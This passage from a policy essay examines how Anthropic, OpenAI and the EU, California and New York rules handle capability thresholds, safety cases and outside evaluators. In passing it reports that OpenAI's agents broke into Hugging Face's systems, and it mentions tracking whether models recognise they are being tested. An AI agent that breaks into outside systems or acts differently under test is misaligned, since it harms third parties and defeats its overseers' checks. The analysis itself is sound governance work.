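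Anthropic could settle such doubts by publishing its conclusion about the newest model under both the old and the new threshold. If the two conclusions agree, the timing of the change hardly matters. If they differ, readers know that the result depends on the new threshold, and the company has to defend that threshold on its merits. A notice period would also help, because Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, and so could revise a threshold and release a model under it the same day. If looser thresholds applied only after, say, 90 days, a company could not use one to allow an imminent launch.

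### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and on 7 August it had said that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. The changes OpenAI described made its practice stricter, even though the timing suggests that the framework had begun to constrain it. For example, it now monitored all use of Astra with tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

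The break-in had also exposed a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, which concentrated on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs and left some other training and testing with tools unmonitored. That would have been a mistake whatever Astra's capabilities were.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the stricter practice kept many research workloads paused. OpenAI nevertheless classified Astra as Critical two weeks later. On 5 November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are the best evidence so far that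 a company will keep to its thresholds when doing so disrupts its research and limits its releases. However, OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny after the break-in, so it might not do the same for a borderline biology result that attracts no attention.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by late November, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will keep the Critical level or how it will treat inconclusive evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A competitor's mistake could then weaken OpenAI's commitment, much as repeated comparison with the latest model lets danger increase gradually.

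Oversight also remains within the organisation. OpenAI writes that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that this committee supposedly has the power to halt a release, and calls the July break-in the most significant test yet of the arrangement. The committee could use this power to penalise managers, but the public would have to rely on it to disclose when managers had broken a commitment.

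#### Rules for everyone

Both companies say they want rules that also apply to their competitors. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities. OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their models' behaviour (RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*).

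A shared rule makes a commitment easier to keep because competitors cannot take a company's customers by being less cautious. This lowers K in the inequality above. But a company that supports a future shared rule can also use the lack of one as a reason to promise less today.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do. They must also apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable with that margin included. This comes closer than the American laws to a rule for inconclusive results, because greater uncertainty requires a larger margin. But the code contains no figure for the margin,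 and companies choose the risk levels themselves. OpenAI, for example, sets its own risk tiers for cyber attacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Signatories must update a model's risk assessment when they have reason to think its conclusion no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They can do less for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. Relying on an earlier assessment has the same drawback as Anthropic's comparisons with its strongest model, because an error in the first assessment carries over to the later ones.

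California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess capability thresholds. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but it does not define the capability at which a developer must act. New York's RAISE Act, effective in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

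Illinois SB 315 adds audits, which make it easier to find out whether a company has kept its commitments. If auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they can report that it skipped a trial it had promised, but they would have no grounds to object if it had never promised one.

| Rule | Who chooses the capability criterion? | Main constraint on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The criterion must be measurable, with a safety margin |
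| California SB 53 | The developer | It must follow its published framework and justify material changes |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Similar to California's |

Legal duties may also not cover the most important promises. OpenAI explains how it complies with the California and EU rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and describes practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company that drops a promise made only in its voluntary document may face little legal risk, although a misleading public statement about it could still cause trouble.

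California's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier starting example, safeguards cost $1 billion a year. Even if the developer bore only a tenth of that cost, ignoring its criterion for less than four days would save enough to cover the fine. For a large company, the law works mainly by making broken promises public.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. The developer has to make this argument, so an inconclusive test leaves it incomplete.

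To argue from the Active Site trial that its new model does not double novices' success, a developer has to show that the 2025 models did not double it, that the new model helps no more than they did, and that users have not become much better at getting help from models. The argument fails at the first step because the trial did not rule out a doubling, since its upper limit was 2.62. Readers would see this immediately in a structured argument, but not if they were told only that the trial "found no significant uplift." The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough even if it does give uplift.

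OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

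OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set specific thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This resembles a criterion fixed in advance. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment, so they would not settle whether a company may release a finished model after an inconclusive biology trial.

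Safety cases can also conflict with pre-registration. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The new rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but let the company choose its evidence after seeing the results. A developer could avoid this by registering in advance how far a model must be from each threshold and how it would respond to each possible result, while leaving the rest of the argument open.

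Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and a developer that judges its own case only has to convince itself. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request one. Anthropic gives reviewers a nearly complete report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information, which gives them more freedom than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. But they cannot block a release, because the chief executive and the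 official responsible for the policy make that decision.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. This check focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it after reaching a wrong conclusion by the correct process.

Reviewers who read a finished report depend on what the company put in it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its tests, could see much more. If the company had registered a criterion, these evaluators could check most parts of it.

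| Part of the criterion | What an embedded evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Date | Whether the company registered the criterion before anyone saw a result |
| Model | Whether it tested the version it plans to release, with safeguards off |
| Tests | Whether it reported every run, including failed and abandoned ones |
| Scoring | Whether it treated refusals, cheating and dropouts as registered |
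| Response | Whether the promised restriction is in place and working |

The check on unreported runs may be the most valuable, because a developer can appear safe by repeating a margin test until it passes and reporting only that run. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later. Such records would help an evaluator notice missing runs, but not tests the company ran elsewhere.

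An evaluator cannot establish from the records that a doubling is the right margin, or that the trial's novices resemble real attackers. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to share its assumptions, and they lose their access if the company ends the arrangement. Anthropic requires its reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and not to depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Embedded evaluators would need the same independence, a contract that the company cannot cancel after a bad result, and the right to publish which branch of the criterion applies.

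Employees can already do some of this work. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, lets staff report violations anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. They know more than any visitor, but their careers, and often their savings, depend on the company.

Even good evaluators can only raise the chance that outsiders notice a broken commitment. Penalties for breaking it have to come from others, such as a regulator or customers whose contracts require the company to follow its criterion. In California, a developer could voluntarily expose itself to a penalty by putting the criterion into the framework that the law requires it to follow. An evaluator's published finding that the developer had ignored the criterion would then be evidence of a violation, although the fine would be small.
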